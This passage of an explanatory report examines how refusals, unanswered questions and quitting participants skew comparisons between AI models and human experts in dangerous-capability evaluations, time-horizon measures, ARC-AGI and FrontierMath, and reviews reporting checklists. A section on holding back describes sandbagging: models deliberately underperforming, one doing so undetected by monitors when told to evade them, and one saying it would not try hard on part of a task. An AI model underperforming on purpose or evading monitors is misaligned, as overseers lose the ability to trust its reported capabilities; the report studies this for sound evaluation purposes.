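The experts' descriptions could have biased the comparison in either direction. GPT-5 benefited from their at least 15 years' experience in deciding what a scan shows, and an expert who suspected cancer might have described a borderline feature in a way that suggested it. But GPT-5 had only three or four facts about each mass, while the experts had the whole scan. Their lead over GPT-5 therefore reflects both better information and better judgment, and the study can't separate the two. The study also tested a model that is now more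 than a year old.

All the patients had surgery, because only tissue could confirm the diagnosis. The sample therefore excludes masses that doctors thought safe to leave alone, which are probably easier to classify. The Bari masses seem to have been hard to classify even compared with those of other surgical patients. Only 8% were single-chambered cysts, which are nearly always benign, compared with 30% in the 2016 data. Accuracy and the share of inconclusive results could both be different in an ordinary clinic.

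Soccio and colleagues started with 339 masses and excluded 39 because the patients had no CA125 result. Prompt B and the separate task of naming the type of growth used CA125, but the Simple Rules and prompt A do not, and ADNEX can work without it.

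## Safety refusals in tests of dangerous knowledge

Before releasing a new model, the large AI developers test whether it could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. They often compare its scores with those of human experts. If a model does worse than experts on a fairly easy test, it probably lacks the ability that worries the developer. A model that outscores experts might give a beginner advice that used to require a specialist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "rule out" and "rule in" thresholds for the scores that would show with high confidence that a model lacks or has such an ability.

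The results help developers decide how heavily to protect a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of that model, labels models "High" if they could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI gives these models stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar category, whose safeguards include filters that check requests as they arrive, limits on who can bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model. Both companies also consider other evidence, such as attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model.

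Most comparisons with experts are in biology. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 included no expert scores for cybersecurity, and sorted hacking challenges by whether they required high-school, collegiate or professional skill.

In the biology tests, the experts answer the questions, but a model trained to be safe may refuse some of them. Marking those refusals as wrong makes the model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous.

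### A model that refuses 15% of the questions

Suppose experts average 45% on a test of 100 questions. A model gets 40 right and 45 wrong, and refuses the other 15. Its overall accuracy is 40%, five points below the experts. On the 85 questions it answered, it scores 47%, two points above them. Its worst-case bounds are 40% and 55%, and the expert average falls between them.

The model would match the experts if it could correctly answer 5 of the 15 questions it refused. If it did as well on those as on the rest, it would get about 7 right and finish slightly ahead. If it guessed at random among the four options, it would get about 4 right and finish slightly behind. The refused questions are also unlikely to be typical, because a safety-trained model tends to refuse whatever looks most dangerous, which leaves the developer with the least information about the most important questions.

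A cautious approach is to count refusals against whatever the developer wants to conclude. To rule out a dangerous ability, the developer should count every refusal as a right answer and check that the model still scores below the experts. Showing that a model has the ability requires counting every refusal as wrong and checking that the model still scores above them. The results in this example don't support either conclusion.

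### Counting refusals as right answers

OpenAI publishes the figures needed for both checks. It searches GPT-6 Astra's replies for refusals, then reports one score that counts refusals as failures and another that counts them as successes. The last column below is calculated from those two scores.

| Test | Expert score | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right | Accuracy on answered questions |
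|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60% |
| Published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43% |
| Unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57% |
| Hands-on lab knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86% |

On the first three tests, refusals don't change whether Astra or the experts score higher. Astra beats the experts on virology and unpublished protocols even if every refusal counts as wrong. On published protocols, it would still trail them if every refusal counted as right. Astra refused 15% of the questions about unpublished protocols, the same share as in the example, but it outscored the experts by too much for those refusals to change the result.

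On the test of hands-on knowledge, the result depends on how refusals are counted. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals or partial answers. Astra would need to get 10 of those 16 right to reach the experts' 80%. That seems likely, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the refused questions may be harder. OpenAI counted Astra as scoring above the experts on this test, bringing the total to three tests out of four, and as a precaution treated it as High.

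The choice of expert score can matter as much as the treatment of refusals. The 80% on the hands-on test is a group score, based on the most common expert answer to each question. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI also reported that an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% on this test. Astra matches that even with every refusal counted as wrong. On published protocols, the median expert scored 42%, which falls between Astra's two scores, so the treatment of refusals would also determine whether Astra beats a typical expert on that test.

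The scoring of refusals also determined whether an earlier model beat the experts. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% on the hands-on test when refusals counted as wrong, 15 points behind the experts, and 83.8% when they counted as right, about 4 points ahead. On the questions it answered, it was right about 80% of the time, level with the experts.

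OpenAI warned that a chart in the GPT-5.6 card showed GPT-5.4's score, 65%, without counting refusals as correct. GPT-5.6 Terra, the best of the new models on this test, scored 84.1% with refusals counted as correct. Comparing the two scores would suggest a large advance, but the gain is only 0.3 points when both models are scored the same way.

Counting refusals as right also makes a model look more capable whenever it becomes more cautious. A model that refused everything would score 100%, as it would on safety tests that reward refusal. Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training. The adjusted score can therefore help rule out a danger, but it isn't useful for tracking progress from one model to the next.

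Few published figures show refusals alongside an expert score, and the clearest come from OpenAI. Some reports don't include an expert score at all. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three reports from spring 2025 and found that Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with other Gemini models. When they added expert scores from other sources, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. One comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

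### Testing a helpful-only model

Developers can avoid most of this guesswork by testing a helpful-only model. Switching off the filters around a released model isn't enough, because the model has also learned to refuse. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, calls a helpful-only model "railfree".

Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for the tests most prone to refusals, and the final model for most of the others. On virology troubleshooting, the helpful-only version scored 56%, compared with an expert average of 22.1%. OpenAI reports an expert score of 31% for the same benchmark because it uses roughly the 80th percentile instead of the average.

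A released model and a helpful-only one can score very differently on longer tasks. SecureBio tested both versions of GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025. Refusals were rare or absent on short knowledge questions, but the released version refused every prompt in the long-form tests and in the agent tests, where a model carries out a series of steps. Its score on both would be zero if refusals counted as wrong and 100% if they counted as right. The helpful-only version did substantially better than experienced people on the agent tests overall, although it scored slightly below them on a lab automation task (0.15 against 0.22).

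In 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with the filters off, scored higher than any human expert on each of four knowledge tests. But the model refused outright to do a biosecurity task on which a version without guardrails set a record.

A helpful-only model is not always more capable than the released one, however. On SecureBio's knowledge tests, the helpful-only GPT-5 sometimes did worse.

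| Test | Released GPT-5 | Helpful-only GPT-5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 37.7% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 48.2% | 32.4% |

Using only the helpful-only version would have understated GPT-5's score on the pathogen test by 11 points, possibly because that version's different training reduced its ability. Anthropic's helpful-only model was an earlier version of Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the dangerous abilities of this model and the final one to be broadly similar, but didn't compare their performance directly. Testing both versions and using the higher score is a sensible precaution. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra on a protein prediction test, where the released model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only one 0.35.

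The experts in SecureBio's table also had an advantage, because each received questions tailored to their own field and so avoided many they might otherwise have left blank. The models had to answer every question, so their lead over the experts is probably larger than the table shows.

### Holding back without refusing

A model can also withhold information without an obvious refusal. It might give a safe but incomplete answer, which OpenAI counts as a refusal on the hands-on test. It might also give a wrong answer on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A deliberate mistake looks the same as an unintentional one, and OpenAI would count both as wrong in its adjusted score. Astra's 45.4% on published protocols is therefore an upper limit only if the model gave no wrong answers on purpose.

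In safety tests, OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without monitors detecting it. A clean report from the monitors is therefore weak evidence that Astra didn't hold back on the biology questions. But the findings came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they aren't evidence that it underperformed on those questions.

Anthropic checked whether its models were holding back in its tests by asking another Claude model to rate transcripts for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort. A researcher then read the nine transcripts with the most worrying ratings. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing a task but decided to make a proper effort. In two, it said it would not try very hard, for safety reasons, at one part of a harmful task. In the last, it declined to use a trick that would have unfairly improved its score.

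Anthropic concluded that this reluctance probably had little effect on its results. The model generally still helped and usually pointed out the weaknesses in its own work, and some of the most important evidence came from harmless tasks that gave it no reason to hold back. Those are good reasons, but the transcript review could easily miss cases where the model held back without saying so.

A model can also score low because its answers are too brief. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, below Anthropic's 0.80 benchmark for notable capability and its predecessor's 0.81. Anthropic found that its answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that the scoring guide rewarded, and did not consider this a real loss of ability. That explanation is plausible, especially since Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on a similar task. But a model that deliberately withheld details would leave much the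 same gaps, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the model was being brief, holding back or lacking knowledge.

### When a weaker model answers instead

Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with filters that stop it from answering requests on certain topics, including much of biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers these requests and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default but can choose to have the weaker model answer. A benchmark score for Fable 5 may therefore include many answers from Opus 4.8.

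Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 often refused biology and cybersecurity questions, so the company let Opus 4.8 answer the ones it refused. The science scores from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, mentioned earlier, were 93% with this help and 56% without it, which implies that Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the right answers. Of the questions Fable 5 answered itself, it got between 89% and 100% right, depending on which model made the remaining mistakes.

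Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives more detailed figures for the next version. Weaker models helped Fable 5.1 on 23 of the 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. The combined score was 85.0%, or 79.0% if those 23 tasks counted as failures. These percentages correspond to 227 and 211 successes, so 16 of the 23 tasks with help succeeded. Fable 5.1 succeeded on 211 (86%) of the 244 tasks it did alone.

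Testers can't always separate the two systems so easily. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, the software sometimes switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 partway through a task. It recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so the testers had to search the logs. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on switched tasks. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks were switched, although the testers reported refusals on about 35%.

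Leaving out the diverted tasks also skews the results, because the filters divert some kinds of task more than others. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused all of the long biology tasks and nearly all of the biosecurity ones, but rarely refused routine data processing. A score on the tasks it answered would mostly reflect its performance on safer, more routine biology.

The results also depend on when the test is run. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut biology-related switches by about 85%. The same questions could produce different scores before and after that update, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

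If researchers compared the released Fable 5 with biology experts, they would partly be testing Opus 4.8. The experts still might not score higher, since Opus 4.8 scored 47% in Anthropic's virology results, which was below Mythos 5's 56% but more than twice the expert average. In cybersecurity, Anthropic says Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 because the filters catch most relevant requests, while Mythos 5 is far ahead on tasks such as exploiting software flaws.

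### The unrestricted model and the released one

Developers deciding what safeguards to build need to know what the unrestricted model can do. Someone might get around the filters or steal the model, and some vetted partners have access to versions with fewer restrictions. Anthropic believes that a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, though it doesn't think such states are prioritizing this. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting results only for safeguarded models makes them look less dangerous than they would be if the safeguards failed.

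Using the safeguarded score for this decision would also be circular. If a model refused every dangerous question and scored zero, the developer might take that score as proof that the model was harmless and remove the safeguards that had produced it.

The risk to the public today depends on the system people can use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score without the filters applies to a version of Fable 5 that the public can't reach, and that a score with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters. Even if a helpful-only model outperforms experts, a would-be attacker might get little help from the released version if it reliably refused the requests that mattered.

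Whether a released model refuses dangerous requests has to be measured separately. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested it on a mixture of dangerous and harmless biology prompts. It answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. These results are better evidence about the released model's safety than its lead over human experts is, but they would not help estimate what a thief could do with an unrestricted copy.

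Anthropic tested the capabilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 separately from their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in both the cybersecurity capability tests and the safeguard tests.

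## Timed tasks on which some people give up

On tasks that take hours, the missing answers are often people's, because many who start do not finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, must account for this when it estimates a model's "time horizon", a widely cited measure of AI progress. The time horizon is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long skilled people take. The model itself is usually several times faster.

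Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The easiest, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, take a person about three seconds, and some of the hardest take eight hours or more. To each model's results they fitted the curve

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%, so the model succeeds half the time when t equals h. The success rate depends on h and t only through their ratio, so if every task took people twice as long, every model's horizon would double.

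### Half of the longer attempts failed

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) on tasks of under a minute, and in 286 of 558 (51%) on longer tasks. In an appendix, the same 286 successes are out of about 460 attempts (62%). On the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. Failed and abandoned attempts don't count. For the 21 tasks with no successful attempt, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

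For seven research tasks, people instead had eight hours to get the best result they could. The task length was therefore set at eight hours, and the average human score became the pass mark for models. That average includes only people who worked for between seven and nine hours, so it still leaves out anyone who quit early.

Models that give up get no such allowance. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 and judged that it had abandoned the task too soon in 16 of them, all of which count against the model.

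The researchers left out the human failures for two reasons. They had too few attempts to work out how the chance of success on each task rises with time. Many people also seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or expertise in the wrong field. Pay contributed to the failures too. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast, so someone who was stuck could earn more by guessing or quitting and moving on to another task.

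### Counting people who didn't finish

Suppose five people try a task. Three finish, after 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two give up after 8 hours. METR's method uses only the first three times and gives a task length of 2.9 hours, their geometric mean. But the other two people worked for nearly three times that long without finishing.

Statisticians call the two unfinished times censored, because we know only that these people would have needed more than 8 hours. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. The methods for dealing with it are called survival analysis, and they use each person's record for as long as it lasts. In the example, 80% of the people are still working just after 2 hours, 60% just after 3 and 40% just after 4. The share falls below half at 4 hours, so the median time is 4 hours, regardless of how far beyond 8 hours the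 last two people would have needed.

Another method assumes that the times follow a particular pattern. Kwa and colleagues found that human times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Fitting that curve to all five people gives a typical time of about 5.4 hours. With so few people, the estimate depends heavily on the method, but both corrections increase it.

The result also depends on when people quit. If the two had stopped after one hour, their records would end before anybody finished, and the median would be 3 hours, almost the same as METR's figure. Standard survival analysis assumes that people who stop would have gone on to need about as long as those still working. People who quit because they are stuck would probably have needed longer, so even the corrected time is probably too short. The estimates of missing exam answers discussed earlier have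 the same weakness.

### What this does to a model's horizon

Longer task times mean longer horizons. If every task's length rose by 39%, as in an increase from 2.9 hours to about 4, every model's horizon would also rise by 39%. Leaving out people's failures therefore makes people look faster and models look less capable. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say they may be underestimating how fast models are improving.

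The effect in METR's own data seems to be about as large. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A 6-hour horizon would become 7.7 to 8.8 hours, so the correction could determine whether a model's horizon reaches a full working day.

The trend is much less sensitive, and the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A correction that lengthens all tasks by the same proportion raises every model's horizon by the same proportion and does not change the growth rate. If horizons double every four months, the whole correction equals about one and a half to two months of progress. The trend could change more if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without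 more data from METR.

### Whether the people who quit were experts

The main argument for METR's method is that a person who quits may lack the expertise the task requires, rather than being a slow expert. If someone stops after eight hours because they don't know the programming language, their time is little evidence of how long the task takes a person who does. Survival analysis would treat both kinds of people as one group. If the two quitters in the example were badly matched to the task, 2.9 hours is the better estimate of an expert's time, and 4 hours describes a pool of contractors that includes some people unsuited to the task.

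An expert who already knew the project might be much faster still. When Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to fix a few real problems in METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's version still needed changes before METR could use it. The models' results on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

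This difference is far larger than the 28% to 47% from failed attempts, and it works in the opposite direction. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its times are probably longer than an expert would need, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. The maintainers' speed doesn't matter for that comparison, but the baseline should include at least some of the failed attempts, because freelancers also get stuck.

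Another option is to compare success rates, which include the human failures. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their contractors in the same way as for models and got about 1.5 hours, although they paid people for up to 8 hours per task. They think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low. OpenAI's o3 had a longer horizon, around 110 minutes. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay, argues that even these imperfect human success rates are a better standard for models than a fixed 50% at every task length.

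The result depends heavily on how well the people would have done with better pay. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from such a comparison, which looks for the task length at which the model's success rate crosses the people's. For Claude Opus 4.5, that length was more than 800,000 years, which means METR's data show no meaningful point at which the people overtake it. If well-paid people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure would be 35.9 minutes.

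### Tasks that nobody timed

METR often has no human attempts at its longest tasks, so it has none to exclude. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that take at least eight hours. It had measured human times for only 5 of these, and the rest have estimated times. METR says on its results page that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

A November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes new tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but this again is an estimate. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week,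 and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time in the 2025 paper was seven months.

Estimating task times avoids the bias from people who quit, but the estimates can be wrong for other reasons. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's task times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people typically differ, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, which is a bigger effect than the failed attempts have.

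Even if human times were measured perfectly, a task's difficulty for a model would not rise steadily with them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly got harder for the systems between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

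### Puzzles that people can "100% solve"

The ARC-AGI tests, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, test-takers see pairs of colored grids, work out the rule that turns the first into the second, and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The foundation calls both 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people on a panel solved each puzzle or game.

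*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) tested 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions. Participants received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. They could leave a puzzle unsolved and return to it later. Giving up on a puzzle counted as a failure only if the person had looked at it for more than five seconds; otherwise it was not counted as an attempt.

People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts at the candidate grids, many of which were left out of the final test. Every puzzle in the final test had at least two solvers among the 2 to 10 people who tried it. The average success rate was 75% by puzzle and 66% over all attempted grids. The 100% figure results from how Chollet and colleagues chose the puzzles, and a typical person would score well below it.

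In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), players had one attempt at each game. After 20 minutes, staff asked them to finish, and at 30 minutes staff stopped them. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed seem to have given up rather than run out of time. The foundation counted only attempts with more than 30 actions, which removes anyone who quit almost at once. It also excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games and abandoned hard ones for easier ones. The foundation thought these people had misunderstood the $5 bonus for each game solved, but looking for easy games was a sensible response to that bonus, much like the METR contractors' quick exits.

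The foundation kept a game only if at least two of about ten players completed every level, which is a low bar for calling a game easy for humans. If each player independently has a 20% chance of completing a game, the game has a 62% chance of passing. If each player has a 30% chance, it has an 85% chance of passing.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. All ten players who tried one game completed it, while only 2 of 14 completed another. The rate is probably lower for the private games used for official scores, which are harder.

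The human baseline for scoring is stricter than one might expect from the 42%. For each level, the foundation ranks only the people who completed it by how few actions they used and takes roughly the middle person's count as the baseline, so people who gave up don't affect it. A model that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, because the ratio of baseline to model actions is squared. A model that gives up or otherwise doesn't complete the level gets zero. The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions.

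When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. A pseudonymous critic, momom2, called the contrast with "100% human-solvable" basically p-hacking (choosing an analysis to get the result one wants) and complained that the paper doesn't report what an average person would score. The complaint about the missing average is fair, but the charge of p-hacking seems too harsh, since ARC Prize published the number of plays and solves for each public game, and even a 42% completion rate is far above what those models could do.

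*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a study of the original ARC puzzles, dealt more openly with people who quit. It gave people recruited online five puzzles each. On the harder set, 242 of 946 people left before the end, so 13.3% of the results were missing. The average score was 64.2%, with reported worst-case bounds of 55.9% and 68.9%. For 98.8% of the same puzzles, at least one person found the solution.

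The analogy test *ARCANA* (2026) also reports both kinds of figure. People averaged 69%, and 96% of the puzzles were solved by at least two people. *ARCANA* kept the 8 puzzles out of 200 that fewer than two people solved, so its 96% is a measured result, whereas the 100% for ARC-AGI followed from its condition for including a puzzle.

### Eight teams and 23 math problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems from the research organization Epoch AI. In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition to get a human baseline. About forty strong math students and specialists competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could use the internet but not AI. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems, and that 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, now obsolete, solved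 22%.

The model therefore beat the average team but not all the teams combined. Teams had less than 12 minutes per problem if they worked together, or roughly 50 minutes of one person's time if they split up. People who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favorite problem. Each team probably had to leave some problems barely touched, and those count the same as wrong answers. Epoch AI thinks people might have done much better with more time.

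The competition's rules also gave teams a reason not to solve as many problems as possible. Advanced problems earned two points and general ones earned one, with a bonus point for each field in which a team solved at least one problem. None of the teams had specialists in all four advanced fields, so the average probably understates what a fully qualified team could do.

Combining the teams fills those gaps in expertise but gives people eight chances at each problem, while the model had one. In a later test on the full benchmark, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 also did better with more chances, solving 29% of the problems with one try and 43% when any of eight tries could count. That 14-point gain is close to the 16 points people gained from combining teams, though the problems were different. A combined human score should therefore be compared with a model's score over several tries.

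Epoch AI's final estimate of the human baseline was 30% to 50%, well above the average team's 19%. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark, so Epoch AI recalculated the scores to match the benchmark's mix. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined teams' score to 52%. By the same calculation, o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but it actually scored 19%, possibly because the competition's easier problems were unusually easy. If the human scores are too high by the same proportion, they should be about 15% and 27%.

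### What "human level" means in each test

| Test | Human figure | Effect of people who fail or give up | A model at human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Typical time of those who succeeded | None | No single level, only a task length |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | None, if two others succeed | Solves every puzzle that two people on a panel solved |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Typical number of actions among those who completed a level | None, if two others complete the game | Completes every level as efficiently as they did |
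| FrontierMath, average team | 19% | Lower the score | Matches a typical team with 4.5 hours |
| FrontierMath, teams combined | 35% | None, if another team succeeds | Solves as many problems as eight teams together |

Suppose ten people try one task. Three finish, in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and seven give up. METR would count this as a 2.9-hour task, and the foundation would count it as solvable by humans. The average human score is 30% and the combined score is 100%. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts scores 50%, well above the average person but well below the combined group. If it does equally well on other tasks of this length, its time horizon is 2.9 hours, the same as if all ten people had finished in about that time.

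## What a fair comparison should report

Readers can rescore a comparison under a different rule only if the researchers publish enough detail about the unanswered questions. Medical journals have had a written standard for such reporting since 2003, and AI researchers have recently begun to write their own.

### Medical checklists

The Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) is a checklist for studies that measure how well a medical test works. More than 200 journals endorse the checklist, whose current version dates from 2015 and has 30 items. Under item 15, authors report "How indeterminate index test or reference standard results were handled", where the index test is the one under study. Under item 16, they report "How missing data on the index test and reference standard were handled".

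Both items concern the rule and don't mention a number, so an author could satisfy item 15 by writing "we excluded indeterminate results" without disclosing how many there were. In its explanation of item 15, the EQUATOR Network encourages authors always to report the number of indeterminate results and the reasons for them, along with any failures to complete the test.

Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended the STARD checklist to AI with 18 new or modified items, after consulting more than 240 people. The items on indeterminate results and missing data keep their old wording under new numbers in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. The 18 new or modified items cover matters such as where the data came from, who labeled the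 data and whether the system is biased. None mentions a system that declines to answer, so researchers have to decide for themselves whether a refusal is an indeterminate result or missing data.

Studies of chatbots that give health advice have a separate checklist, set out in *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025). It has 12 items with 39 subitems, none of which calls for a count of refusals. Researchers must publish all of the chatbot's responses, however, so a reader could count the refusals. They must also describe how wrong responses differed from the right answer, which might reveal non-answers. In a hypothetical example, the collaborative counts a response without a clinical decision as incorrect.

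### AI checklists

The first version of the STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues, which covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, is more thorough about human baselines. Under it, developers who compare a model with people should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also report the participants' scores with a measure of uncertainty, the time and resources participants had, and what motivated them to do well. Finally, developers should report any important difference between the human and AI tests, for instance if experts answered only questions in their own field.

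The standard is weaker on unanswered questions. Developers should disclose how much refusals affected the results "if applicable", for example by giving the number of questions refused. A developer needs this for full credit on a criterion about safeguards but can get half credit without it. McCaslin and colleagues' example of good reporting mentions "a high refusal rate" and the 12 hours staff spent trying to get around it, but doesn't give the rate. No criterion specifically covers questions that people left blank.

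Conference checklists go into less detail. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compiled 22 concerns about evaluation from 257 papers and looked for them in the checklists for ACL, a group of conferences on language processing, and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The ACL checklist addresses 8 of the concerns and the NeurIPS checklist addresses 6. Both require authors who tested people to describe the instructions and the pay. ACL authors also have to give the settings of their scoring software, and could mention refusals there. None of the 22 concerns is specifically about unanswered questions, which suggests that the problem has had little attention in the field.

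### How well researchers follow the standards

Two audits of radiology journals show that having a checklist isn't enough to ensure complete reporting. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) examined 114 studies in *European Radiology*, which began encouraging authors to use the STARD checklist in 2017. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) examined 66 studies in *Radiology*, which made the checklist compulsory in 2016. The table gives the share of studies that reported each item.

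| | *European Radiology*, 2015 | *European Radiology*, 2019 | *Radiology*, 2015 | *Radiology*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How authors handled indeterminate results | 17% | 6% | 28% | 22% |
| How authors handled missing data | 29% | 25% | 31% | 22% |
| Table of test results against the reference standard | 10% | 19% | 5% | 11% |
| Flow diagram of participants | 21% | 50% | 38% | 96% |

Flow diagrams became much more common in both journals, perhaps because an editor can see at a glance whether a paper has one. Reporting of indeterminate results didn't improve in either journal, and the small declines could be due to chance, since they involve only 4 to 11 studies per group.

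The audits may make authors look more careless than they were. Stahl and colleagues dropped a different item, on the choice of reference standard, because they couldn't tell whether authors had omitted it or had no alternatives to discuss. The item on indeterminate results has the same problem, because authors who had none may not have mentioned them. Authors could avoid this ambiguity by reporting a zero.

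Researchers who compare two diagnostic tests often leave out what readers need to check the comparison. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Vali, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 100 such studies. In 90 of them, at least some patients took both tests, but only 9 of the 90 showed how often the two tests agreed and disagreed in people with and without the disease. Of the 100 studies, 64 included no measure of uncertainty for the comparison.

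Human baselines for AI are often poorly documented. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that test models with questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't give the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues note that the original studies may still have been careful, but readers can't tell from the reports.

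They also measured how much the missing details matter by giving people and 20 models the same 960 two-option questions. People got 66.9% right when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen models beat the first score, but only six beat the second. For the other seven, whether the model is "better than humans" depends on how long people saw the image and when they read the question, which benchmark reports almost never state.

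Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring, and reporting how many people answered each question. Their list of details to report doesn't include the number of unanswered questions.

### A reporting template

The template below has seven lines, which could fit in one table of a paper or model report.

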